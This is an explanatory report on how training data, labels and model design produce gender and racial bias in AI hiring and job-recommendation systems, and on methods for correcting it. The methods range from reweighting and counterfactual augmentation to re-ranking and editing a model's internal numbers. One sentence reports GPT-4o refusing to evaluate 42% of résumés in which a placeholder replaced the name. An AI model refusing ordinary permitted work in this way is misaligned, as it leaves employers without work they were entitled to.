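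Retraining once for every document would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues approximated the effect of removing each one. A document affects the embedding through the pairs of words that occur near each other in it, so they subtracted its pairs from the total and estimated how far the few words in the bias test would move. They tried the method on Wikipedia articles and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and its predictions were very close to the results of actually removing documents.

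The researchers used GloVe, an embedding method, to find the 10,000 documents that most increased the bias. Removing those documents cut the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11 in word2vec, another common embedding method. This suggests that the bias came from the text and is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. But the researchers picked the documents for their effect on this particular test, so the large drop doesn't mean that the embedding had lost its other gender associations.

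*Pythia* (2023) ran similar experiments on language models, repeating parts of several models' pretraining after changing how often men's and women's pronouns appeared. For one model, the altered part was the last 21% of training, or 63 billion tokens. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more targeted change. The researchers found training documents that mentioned the jobs in a test called WinoBias, replaced the stereotypical pronouns with the opposite ones, and retrained the models. WinoBias has 783 sentence pairs, with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. It counts as biased if it succeeds when the pronoun fits the stereotype of that person's job and fails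 when the pronoun doesn't. Bias fell in both model sizes they tried, for both mostly male and mostly female jobs.

They trained each model three times. Two runs on identical data can differ by chance, so an investigator who retrains only once on the old data and once on the new can mistake that variation for an effect of the data.

These experiments are strong evidence that, in base models, the pronouns in documents about a job can cause gender bias about that job. The experiments kept the objective and the test the same and involved no post-training, so none of these can explain the change in bias.

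None of these experiments retrained a system that recommends jobs or people, and working out whom "she" refers to is a different task from ranking applicants. Reversing every stereotypical pronoun is also a far larger change than adding some women's résumés to a data set, so the experiments don't show how much a modest correction would achieve. The audit of pymetrics came closer because it changed which employees a hiring model learned from, but it used artificial data.

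Data attribution starts from a model's behaviour and estimates which training examples were responsible. With real hiring records, nobody knows which examples those are, so researchers first test the methods on faults they have planted. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection and 150 added biographies of female physicians falsely labelled "nurse". A good attribution method should pick out the 150 mislabelled biographies.

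The planted fault is label bias in 1.5% of the records. Counting the men and women in the data wouldn't reveal it, which is a reason to check individual records as well as totals when a system treats women badly.

### The lack of evidence on race

Almost all of this research is about gender. The OLMo studies, the studies of training checkpoints and the experiments that retrained language models all tested gendered words. Fuentes and Mueller included race, but they studied the model's internals, not its training data.

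Kirk and colleagues also covered ethnicity, and found that GPT-2's answers were close to the real ethnic mix of many US jobs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they scaled the answers so that each group's total matched its share of the US workforce. If Black women were 6% of workers, a model that ignored ethnicity and gender would, after scaling, show 6% Black women in every job, which would be roughly right for many jobs.

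One practical reason for the gap is that English marks gender with a few pronouns that a program can swap across billions of words, whereas race usually appears only through names, places, dialect or an occasional direct mention. Swapping a name changes how rare the name is and how many tokens it has, as well as its associations, and rewriting dialect can change the meaning of the text.

An and Rudinger found that balancing the names in a model's fine-tuning data had little effect. None of these researchers rewrote a pretraining corpus to test the source of racial bias about jobs. Training data is a plausible cause of this bias, but the explanation is mostly untested.

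### Checking the rival causes

Anyone who blames unrepresentative data for a system's bias should first check the other likely causes. Each check below changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender or race as a direct input | Blank the field, keeping the rest of the profile | The gap shrinks without retraining |
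| Biased labels | Have people relabel the same records without seeing gender or race, then retrain | The gap shrinks although the mix of people is the same |
| The objective | Train on the same people to predict something else, such as completed applications instead of clicks | The gap changes although the mix of people is the same |
| Post-training | Give the same prompts to the model before and after it | The gap appears, grows or reverses afterwards |
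| The prompt | Reword the request to the same model | The gap depends on the wording |

The first check is the easiest and would probably have removed much of the gap on the Chinese job boards, but it shows only how the bias reaches the recommendations. The second and third require access to the training process, which outsiders never had for Amazon's tool.

If a gap remains after these checks, the last test is to retrain the system several times on data that match a named reference population, and compare the results with those from the same number of runs on the original data. Both datasets should follow the same labeling rules, because a change in the labels could otherwise look like an effect of the new mix of people.

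Causes can also interact, in which case no single figure describes how much of the bias the data caused. Suppose a job board recommends jobs to women that pay 10% less than the jobs it recommends to men. The gap falls to 4% if the board drops the gender field, to 3% if it retrains on different data, and to 2% if it does both. One investigator could correctly report that dropping the field removes 60% of the gap, and another that changing the data removes 70%, even though doing both removes only 80%.

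## Correcting the training data

If retraining shows that the data caused a bias, the developer has to decide whether to add, drop or rewrite records. Each method works for some data faults and not others.

| Fault in the data | What can help | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records of a group | Collecting new records | Copying the old ones, which adds no information |
| A skewed link between group and occupation | Balancing men and women within each occupation | Equal totals of men and women |
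| Biased labels | New labels, or weights that depend on both group and outcome | More records with the same labels |
| Records shaped by earlier recommendations | Outcomes for people or jobs the system would have passed over | More logs from the same system |

### Collecting more records

A model can learn more about a scarce group only from new records. The firm that had interviewed only 20 women would need to interview about 400 in total to cut the margin of error on their success rate from 22 percentage points to 5. Li and colleagues' screener, which favours applicants whose predicted success is uncertain, would collect such records during normal hiring.

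Collecting résumés for research is slow, and the method of collection affects who is in the data. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) describes a year-long campaign that asked people in Europe to donate their CVs. It collected 1,211, half of them from women. The donors were representative of the European workforce in gender and age, but ethnic minorities and disabled people were overrepresented. Computing, engineering and office jobs were also overrepresented, probably because the campaign ran online. A model trained on these CVs would therefore have relatively few examples of manual workers, even though the data is balanced by gender.

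A very large data set can still have too few examples of some groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection has about 400,000 biographies, but *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) reports that its training set includes fewer than 100 female DJs and fewer than 100 male paralegals. The 2023 paper treats such groups as too small for its correction method.

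### Resampling

Resampling changes the mix without collecting anything. A developer drops records from the larger group (down-sampling) or repeats records from the smaller one (over-sampling).

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared several kinds of balance on 257,000 of the biographies, covering 28 occupations. They trained classifiers to predict occupation and measured the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates. They balanced the data either by dropping records or by keeping every record and weighting some more heavily than others.

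| What the researchers balanced | Method | Records | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Total men and women | Dropping | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Total men and women | Weighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Men and women within each occupation | Dropping | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Men and women within each occupation | Weighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
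| Every combination of gender and occupation | Dropping | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |
| Every combination of gender and occupation | Weighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |

Including equal numbers of men and women overall hardly helped, because the smaller gender already made up about 46% of the records. The problem was that men and women were unevenly distributed across occupations. Dropping records to balance the genders within each occupation cut the gap by about 40% but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Some of that lost accuracy had probably come from guessing occupation from gender, which often works when occupations are skewed by gender, as when most surgeons are men.

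Balancing the groups quickly reduces the number of usable examples. In the 5,000-record version, two genders and 28 occupations make 56 groups, and each has to be cut to the size of the smallest, about 90 records. Adding four racial categories would make 224 groups. An employer with 1,000 records would then have fewer than five per group on average, and none for many groups.

Weighting all the records worked better than dropping some of them for one kind of balance and worse for another, so neither method is always preferable. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) also reports that both methods reduced bias on these biographies but lowered performance. It attributes this to dropping too many records in one method and, in the other, to using fixed weights that do not reflect how hard each occupation is to recognise. A method that adjusted the sampling during training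 reduced bias with the smallest drop in performance.

### Reweighting

The best-known weights come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Each record's weight depends on its group and its outcome:

weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) / share of records with both

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated. In an example with ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women got the job.

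| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men hired | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2 |

After weighting, both groups have a hiring rate of 60%. A model that can't use weights can learn from a sample drawn in the weighted proportions.

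The Kamiran and Calders weights can correct a penalty that remains even when the training data has equal numbers of men and women. In case B, where the firm hired 90 of 900 men but only 5 of 100 equally qualified women, they give each hired woman a weight of 1.9 and bring both hiring rates to 9.5%, which removes the penalty. However, the model still has only five hired women to learn from. If three of them attended the same college, it may overrate that college.

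The method assumes that the two hiring rates should have been equal. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a case in which this assumption is wrong. They generated data with accurate labels, in which the smaller group made up a fifth of the records. The positive outcome occurred in 13.5% of that group and 10% of the larger one. This could describe an engineering job for which few women apply, but a larger share of the women than of the men are qualified.

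Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups, but roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from the model missing more of the smaller group's positive cases. The share it missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought the correction had done no harm.

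For a simple logistic regression that includes the group, the change in a group's scores is:

shift = ln(odds of a positive outcome overall) − ln(odds in the group)

Here the overall rate is 10.7%, so the smaller group's shift is ln(0.107/0.893) − ln(0.135/0.865) = −0.26. The smaller group moves furthest because the overall rate is always closest to the larger group's rate. When the smaller group had the lower rate (7%), its missed cases fell by 11.2 points and the larger group's rose by 2.0 points.

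The simulations are motivated by healthcare and don't model discrimination in the labels. If recruiters unfairly rejected qualified women, raising women's scores would correct an error. A developer therefore needs evidence about who was qualified before choosing these weights.

Kamiran and Calders also describe changing the labels. A model ranks the applicants, and the developer relabels the highest-ranked rejected women as hired and an equal number of the lowest-ranked hired men as rejected. In the ten-applicant example, one swap gives each group three hires. The weakness is that the model was trained on the biased decisions. Asking people to judge the records again without seeing the applicants' gender costs more but avoids this problem.

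### Adding copies with the gender swapped

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each record with a different gender or name and the same label. In case B, this would produce 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 95 hires in each group, so stated gender would no longer predict the outcome.

Proxies for gender remain in the data, though. Suppose 40 of the women in case B went to a women's college and the firm hired two of them. Their copies would be men with the same college and outcomes, so the model would still learn that the college roughly halves an applicant's chances. The copies would also be implausible, since few men attend women's colleges.

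*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that, in a text classification task, adding a copy of every sentence with the pronouns swapped cut the gap in accuracy between male and female examples from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7. Overall accuracy fell to 95.6%, which the researchers attribute to the many near-duplicates. Adding examples written by a language model left a larger gap of 1.9 points.

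The best evidence on occupations is the pronoun-swapping experiment in *Rewriting History*, although it didn't involve job recommendations. *Rewriting History* edited the original documents instead of adding edited copies, and only in a short, early stretch of pretraining. Bias fell more in the smaller model, which was more biased to begin with.

Swapped copies can also fill gaps that resampling can't. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) needed 1,100 biographies each of attorneys and paralegals, with a chosen mix of men and women. When there weren't enough real biographies for a mix, it edited the gender in others. Its test set included only paralegal biographies that its editing program could turn into male, female and neutral versions. This left 291, only 48 of them originally about men. A test like this leaves out the texts that are hardest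 to swap, such as those in which gender is part of someone's career.

Simple word lists can produce nonsense, so some developers have a language model choose the replacement. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) gives instructions for this. In an example about age, it recommends replacing "young" in "young researcher" with "senior", from a list of candidates that includes "oldmen" and "geezer". The result reads naturally, but "senior researcher" is usually a rank, so on a résumé the swap would change the person's qualifications as well as their age.

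### Writing artificial résumés

Artificial résumés avoid the privacy problems of real ones, and a developer can produce as many as needed. They are also useful for testing. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), building dozens of matched résumés for each type of job, and again whenever the matching model changes, is too expensive for companies that update their models often.

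Saldivar and colleagues used the donated CVs to create 1,730 artificial ones designed to have similar statistical properties. They warn that artificial data inherits the errors and gaps of its source. The overrepresentation of office workers, for example, would carry over unless someone corrected it.

When a language model generates profiles of people, the profiles reproduce its stereotypes. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write over 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, without specifying gender or race. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each made every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 made 99% of workers the same gender. Gemini's profiles were more varied, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Averaged over the four models, Black workers' share of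 the profiles was 9 percentage points below their share of the real workforce.

The errors didn't always follow the usual stereotypes. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those the generated majority was female. Women were 85% of Gemini's software developers, compared with 20% of real ones. That is above both the workforce share and an even split, so anyone who assumed that a generator always exaggerates male dominance would correct in the wrong direction.

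Specifying each person's gender and race would correct the number of people in each group, but the wording can still differ by gender, as it did in the PNAS study's résumés.

Another problem is that synthetic data and its labels can come from the same source. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) used Google's Gemini models to write the data, make the counterfactual versions and judge which résumés were relevant to which jobs. If Gemini's judgments undervalue some candidates, a search tool with the same bias could score well when tested on this dataset. Having people check a sample of the relevance labels would help detect this.

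### Removing names and gendered words

Deleting the gender field is the simplest change, but its effect varies widely. Kamiran and Calders trained a classifier on Dutch census data to predict whether people had high-level occupations. The rate at which it predicted such occupations was 34.9 percentage points higher for men than for women, and removing the sex column cut this gap to 17.9 points. On US census data about income, removing the column barely changed the gap (16.5 points before and 16.7 after), because other columns carried the same information.

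*ConFit v2* (2025) tested the effect of putting gender back into the résumés in a system that matches résumés to jobs. In the training résumés whose gender was known, 72% of the candidates were men. Adding gender widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%, or about 6% with a different way of choosing the bad matches for training, so leaving it out helped modestly.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) report a much larger benefit in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. They used 24,000 invented profiles, half of men and half of women. Each profile had a fair suitability score and a gender-biased one. They trained models on the biased scores, using nine kinds of text embedding, then checked whether the models could find the 100 candidates with the highest fair scores.

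| | Original biographies | Names, pronouns and titles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Split of the model's top 100 between men and women | 81–19 to 75–25 | 60–40 to 52–48 |
| Share of the best men found | 90–98% | 78–86% |
| Share of the best women found | 35–47% | 61–71% |
| Accuracy of guessing gender from the profile | 97–99% | 75–80% |

The first column clearly shows that equal numbers of men and women did not correct the biased labels. Removing the gendered words helped a great deal, and the average of the men's and women's figures rose with every embedding. A developer with only the biased scores couldn't have seen this improvement, and the cleaned-up model would have looked less accurate with several embeddings. But the profiles are artificial, and real résumés contain more proxies for gender.

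Replacing gendered words in résumés did not reduce the gender pay gap in matched jobs in one study. For *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022), Rus, Luppes and colleagues used about 900,000 real résumés and 12 million vacancies from a recruitment company, which had already removed names and contact details. They replaced words such as "she" and "woman" with neutral ones, retrained the embeddings, and matched 10,000 résumés to the most similar vacancies. Jobs matched to men paid an average of €0.81 an hour more than jobs matched to women before the change and €0.95 more after it, or about €1,680 and €1,900 a year. Accuracy at predicting a job seeker's industry stayed at 90%.

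The increase is small and could be due to chance, but there was clearly no improvement. Since the names had already been removed, there may have been few gendered words left to replace. Given one man's résumé and one woman's, a classifier could still tell which was which 93% of the time, compared with 94% before. Some of the pay gap may also reflect real differences in occupation, which replacing pronouns wouldn't affect.

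Developers can remove gender from the model's input but store it separately, because they need it to calculate weights and check the results. In the *ConFit v2* study, only about 15% of the résumés included a gender, which limits any correction that depends on this information.

### Choosing the target

Every form of balancing needs a target. Suppose a training set has 1,000 civil engineers, 200 of them women, with the same reference populations as in the earlier invented example.

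| Target | Women's share | Weight per woman | Weight per man | Men left if the developer drops records instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current workforce | 20% | 1 | 1 | 800 |
| Qualified applicants | 30% | 1.5 | 0.875 | 467 |
| Even split | 50% | 2.5 | 0.625 | 200 |

Workforce share is a measurable target that keeps the data true to life. Using it for comparison would have shown that Gemini's 85% female software developers were an error. But van der Linden and colleagues describe labour statistics as a baseline for comparison, not an ideal. A model that learns who does which job from such data will keep recommending engineering mainly to men. The statistics can also be too coarse, and those van der Linden and colleagues used had no figures for combinations such as Black women in each occupation.

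The qualified pool suits decisions about whom to interview and doesn't count past hiring decisions against women, but someone has to define "qualified" and measure it. If the definition requires ten years in the occupation, it excludes women whom employers turned away ten years ago.

An even split avoids that judgement. It gives the model as much evidence about women as about men in each job, and it weakens the link between gender and occupation. Han and colleagues used this target to cut the gap in their biography data, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points when they dropped records to reach it. With only 200 women, though, an even split means either giving each woman's record a lot of influence or discarding three-quarters of the men's records.

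A target for the mix of people in the data is also different from a target for their outcomes. The Kamiran and Calders weights leave each group's share of the records unchanged and make the hiring rates equal. Equal hiring rates are a sensible goal if the groups are equally qualified, but otherwise they can lead to the errors that Ionescu and colleagues found. Developers should choose both targets before they see the results, or they can pick whichever one makes the data look fair.

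### Documenting the data, and what buyers can't change

A useful record for judging a correction later includes the source and date of the data, who decided the labels, how many people's gender and race are known, and which groups are over- or underrepresented compared with which population. It also lists any data entries the developer dropped, weighted, edited or generated, and any model used to generate them. Saldivar and colleagues' account of their donors covers much of this, including the groups they know are overrepresented.

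The correction method needs documentation too, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) offers a standard form for it. Its entry for reweighting, for example, specifies that the method is useful only if the model can use the weights.

An employer can ask the seller of a hiring tool for such records. With a general language model, an employer often has nothing comparable to inspect, because few developers publish their pretraining data. The data alone wouldn't be enough to correct the model either. *Rewriting History* repeated parts of OLMo 2's pretraining, which required the text in its original order, saved copies of the model from partway through training, and the internal state of the training algorithm at those points. All of this was available because OLMo 2 is an open model, but the cost of computing still limited the study to short stretches of training.

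Most buyers can change only the examples they use for fine-tuning, if the developer allows fine-tuning. They can balance, reweight or edit those examples, but that may not undo what the model learned in pretraining, as An and Rudinger found with names.

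## Correcting the model, the ranking or the instructions

A company that can't change a system's training data can still edit the model's internal numbers, reorder its results, reword its instructions or have people review its choices. Editing the numbers requires access to the model itself, which buyers of commercial hiring tools usually lack.

### Removing a gender direction from embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found a direction running from male to female in a word embedding, also proposed a way to remove it. If w is a word's embedding and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is:

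w′ = w − (w · g) g

The dot product w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that much. This is called projection.

In the earlier example, each embedding had two numbers, the second of which stood for gender. John's résumé scored 0.87 against an engineering ad at (0.9, −0.3), and Mary's scored 0.75. Projection sets the second number to zero in all three embeddings, so both résumés then score 0.81.

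Real embeddings spread information about gender across several numbers. Suppose there is a third number, for hobbies, which is −0.2 for the ad, −0.1 for John and 0.3 for Mary. After projection, John scores 0.83 and Mary 0.75, because the hobbies number still raises his score relative to hers.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) demonstrated this problem in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, applied the projection, and used a program to sort the corrected embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. "Nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words that had originally been closer to "she".

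Later methods remove every direction that a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum, could use to identify gender. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that a nonlinear classifier can still recover gender. For example, if two numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, neither number alone reveals gender, but their product does.

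Simai and colleagues trained one network to compress each embedding and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. They penalised any statistical link between the compressed version and gender. On De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, a classifier then guessed gender correctly about 56% of the time, close to chance, while another identified the right occupation about 74% of the time. At a similar level of gender removal, the best earlier method reached about 61% accuracy on occupation.

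Simai and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which isn't true of occupations. About 85% of the surgeons in the biographies are men, so an embedding that reveals someone is a surgeon also reveals that they are probably a man. Removing every trace of gender would therefore remove some information about people's work. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and didn't test their method on job recommendations.

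### Training against an adversary

Rus and colleagues, whose replacement of gendered words failed to narrow the pay gap in matched jobs, had more success with adversarial training. They used the same 12 million vacancy texts and 900,000 résumés, and trained three networks together. The first, the generator, rewrote each résumé's embedding. The second used the new embedding to predict which of 21 industries the job seeker was interested in, and the third, the adversary, tried to guess the job seeker's gender. The generator learned to help the second network and mislead the adversary, so in effect it minimised:

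error in predicting industries − adversary's error in predicting gender

They gave the two parts equal weight. More weight on the second part would hide gender better but lose more information about industries.

| | Original embeddings | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Men's average pay minus women's in matched jobs | €0.81 an hour | €0.09 an hour |
| Men's median pay minus women's | €0.22 an hour | €0.33 an hour |
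| Accuracy at predicting industries | 90% | 89% |
| Share of job seekers' chosen industries that the model found | 37% | 21% |
| Chance of telling a woman's résumé from a man's | 94% | 82% |

The average pay gap between jobs recommended to men and to women fell from about €1,680 a year to €180, which is small enough to be due to chance. Average pay in the recommended jobs rose for both groups, by €1.06 an hour for men and €1.78 for women.

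The fourth row shows that the model became worse at identifying people's interests. The share of people interested in legal work whom it identified fell from 45% to 9%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because most people choose only a few of the 21 industries, so a model that nearly always predicts "no" will usually be right. The pay gap also widened in five industries. In education and research, women's matched jobs went from paying €1.39 an hour more than men's to paying €1.41 less.

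Rus and colleagues did not test the system on real users. They only compared pay in the matched jobs, and had no data on whether the matches were good. A system that recommended jobs at random would also have no gender pay gap, so the smaller gap is an improvement only if the recommendations remained useful. The drop from 37% to 21% is a reason to doubt that they did. Gender also remained fairly easy to detect.

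### Re-ranking to a target share

Re-ranking changes the order of a model's results without changing the model. The best-known example is LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. The target for each gender is its share of the members who match the recruiter's search. In the first k places, each gender must have at least its target share of k, rounded down. The program fills the list from the top, choosing the highest-scoring remaining candidate unless that would leave a gender below its minimum. In that case, it chooses the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender.

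Here is an invented list of ten, with scores out of 100, for a search in which 40% of the matching candidates are women.

| Place | Ranked by score | Women required so far | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | 0 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | Man, 94 | 0 | Man, 94 |
| 3 | Man, 92 | 1 | Woman, 89 |
| 4 | Man, 91 | 1 | Man, 92 |
| 5 | Man, 90 | 2 | Woman, 86 |
| 6 | Woman, 89 | 2 | Man, 91 |
| 7 | Man, 88 | 2 | Man, 90 |
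| 8 | Man, 87 | 3 | Woman, 84 |
| 9 | Woman, 86 | 3 | Man, 88 |
| 10 | Man, 85 | 4 | Woman, 83 |

The number of women rises from two to four. Women with scores of 84 and 83 replace two men with scores of 87 and 85, and the average score falls from 89.7 to 89.2. With the usual weights for the attention each place gets, women's share of the exposure rises from 14% to 33%. It is still below 40% because rounding down lets men keep the first two places.

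LinkedIn tested the method on real users. Geyik and colleagues report that nearly three times as many searches gave representative results, with no significant effect on business metrics, though these don't measure how well the people hired did their jobs. The company then extended the method to all users of its recruiting product.

One objection to re-ranking is that the man who scored 87 was a better candidate than the woman who scored 83. If the score's margin of error is 5 points, though, that gap doesn't reliably show that he was better. Her score may also be too low if the model learned from biased decisions, which is a good reply to the objection when there is evidence of such bias. But re-ranking promotes the highest-scoring women whether or not the model underrated them, so if the scores are accurate, it excludes slightly better candidates.

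The legal objection is that the program treats individuals differently because of their sex. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. Defenders can answer that a search page isn't a test, that recruiters can keep scrolling, and that the program aims to reflect the qualified pool, not to meet a quota of hires. That defence is weaker if an employer interviews only the ten people on the list. In its 1997 Marschall ruling, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a preference for women in jobs where they were underrepresented, but only between equally qualified candidates and with room to consider each man's circumstances. Replacing a candidate who scored 87 with one who scored 83 would be hard to defend under that ruling unless the employer could show that the scores were effectively equal.

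### Telling a language model to ignore gender and race

The easiest way to correct a language model is to give it an instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The models read real IT résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and decided whether to interview each candidate.

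In a simple test without details about the employer, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, but gaps reached 15 points with individual instructions. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

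Meta's description praised diversity, which could have caused the preference, but removing that praise made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tests one prompt therefore can't assume the result will hold for a slightly different one.

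Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, partly replicated this in Japanese. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 60 résumés for finance and healthcare jobs, with each résumé shown under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard names and gender reduced the gap to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

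They also tested software that hid the names, and the gap almost vanished. This was nearly guaranteed, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Even so, about 17% of the pairs got different scores with the names hidden. Real résumés contain other clues. In Karvonen and Marks' tests, models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown or Emory. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the name.

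Keita and colleagues found that telling models to act as a senior expert with fairness training narrowed the pay gap in some and widened it in others. The pay gap favoured men, whereas the interview gaps favoured women, so an employer who uses one model for both tasks has to test it separately on each.

### Editing a language model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks also tried a correction inside the model, similar to projection. At each layer of the network, they subtracted the average internal numbers for one group from those for the other to get a direction for race and another for gender. They then changed the model's numbers as it read a résumé:

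v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the list of internal numbers at one point in the text, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If the averages are 3 for white names and 1 for Black names, b is 2, and résumés at 3.4 and 0.7 both move to 2. The projection used on word embeddings would have moved both to 0, but when the researchers tried that on Google's Gemma 3 models, the models stopped giving valid answers.

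In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also reduced the gap caused by college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the directions from separate, artificial examples that didn't mention colleges. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge exam, and interview rates in tests without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

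The evidence for this edit is better than the evidence for instructions, but it is narrow. The résumés all came from IT, the only racial groups were Black and white, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. An employer also can't make this edit to a model it can access only through another company's servers.

The closest support from 2026 for internal editing comes from a task other than hiring. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), internal editing reduced dialect bias more than prompting or fine-tuning did in all six models tested. One measure of the bias fell by 7% to 21%, which left much of it in place. Replications of Karvonen and Marks' edit on hiring decisions would be more useful.

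Equal decisions also don't prove that a model has lost demographic information. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved Black and white applicants at similar rates, but its internal activations for the two groups diverged further from layer to layer. By amplifying this difference in a middle layer, the researchers could reverse almost all decisions of one kind. A model that passes a paired audit may therefore be easy to make biased again.

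### The risk of correcting too far

A correction designed for a bias against women, such as adding a fixed bonus to their scores, can widen the gap in a model that already favours them. LinkedIn's method is less prone to this because it also sets a minimum for men.

It also helps to know what the model does when no demographic group is stated. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small models to play a job seeker and rate their interest in each job ad out of ten.

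| Job seeker's stated race | Equal opportunity ads | Cultural fit ads |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 8.18 | 7.45 |
| White | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black or African American | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Asian American | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Hispanic American | 8.52 | 7.27 |

Describing the job seeker as white hardly changed the ratings, while describing the job seeker as Black raised them for one kind of ad and lowered them for the other. A fixed correction for Black job seekers would therefore overshoot for some ads and widen the gap for others.

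### Human review at Denmark's largest job portal

Employers often answer concerns about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined how that worked at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya is employed. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

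The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each method, the researchers took the share of available women whom recruiters contacted and divided it by the same share for men. For the AI alone, they calculated this ratio as if Jobindex had contacted the top candidates on the AI's list.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI list alone (hypothetical) | 0.699 |
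| Recruiters who skipped the AI list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the AI list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – contacted from the AI list | 0.791 |
| – found in the later search | 0.876 |

The group that recruiters chose from the AI's list was more balanced than the AI's top candidates, and the combination of AI and recruiters had the highest ratio. The paper reports a difference of 0.063 between the combined and manual methods, but the averages in the table differ by only 0.041.

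The study can't establish that using the list made recruiters fairer, because recruiters chose when to use it, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's top candidates were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), which suggests that those vacancies differed from the rest.

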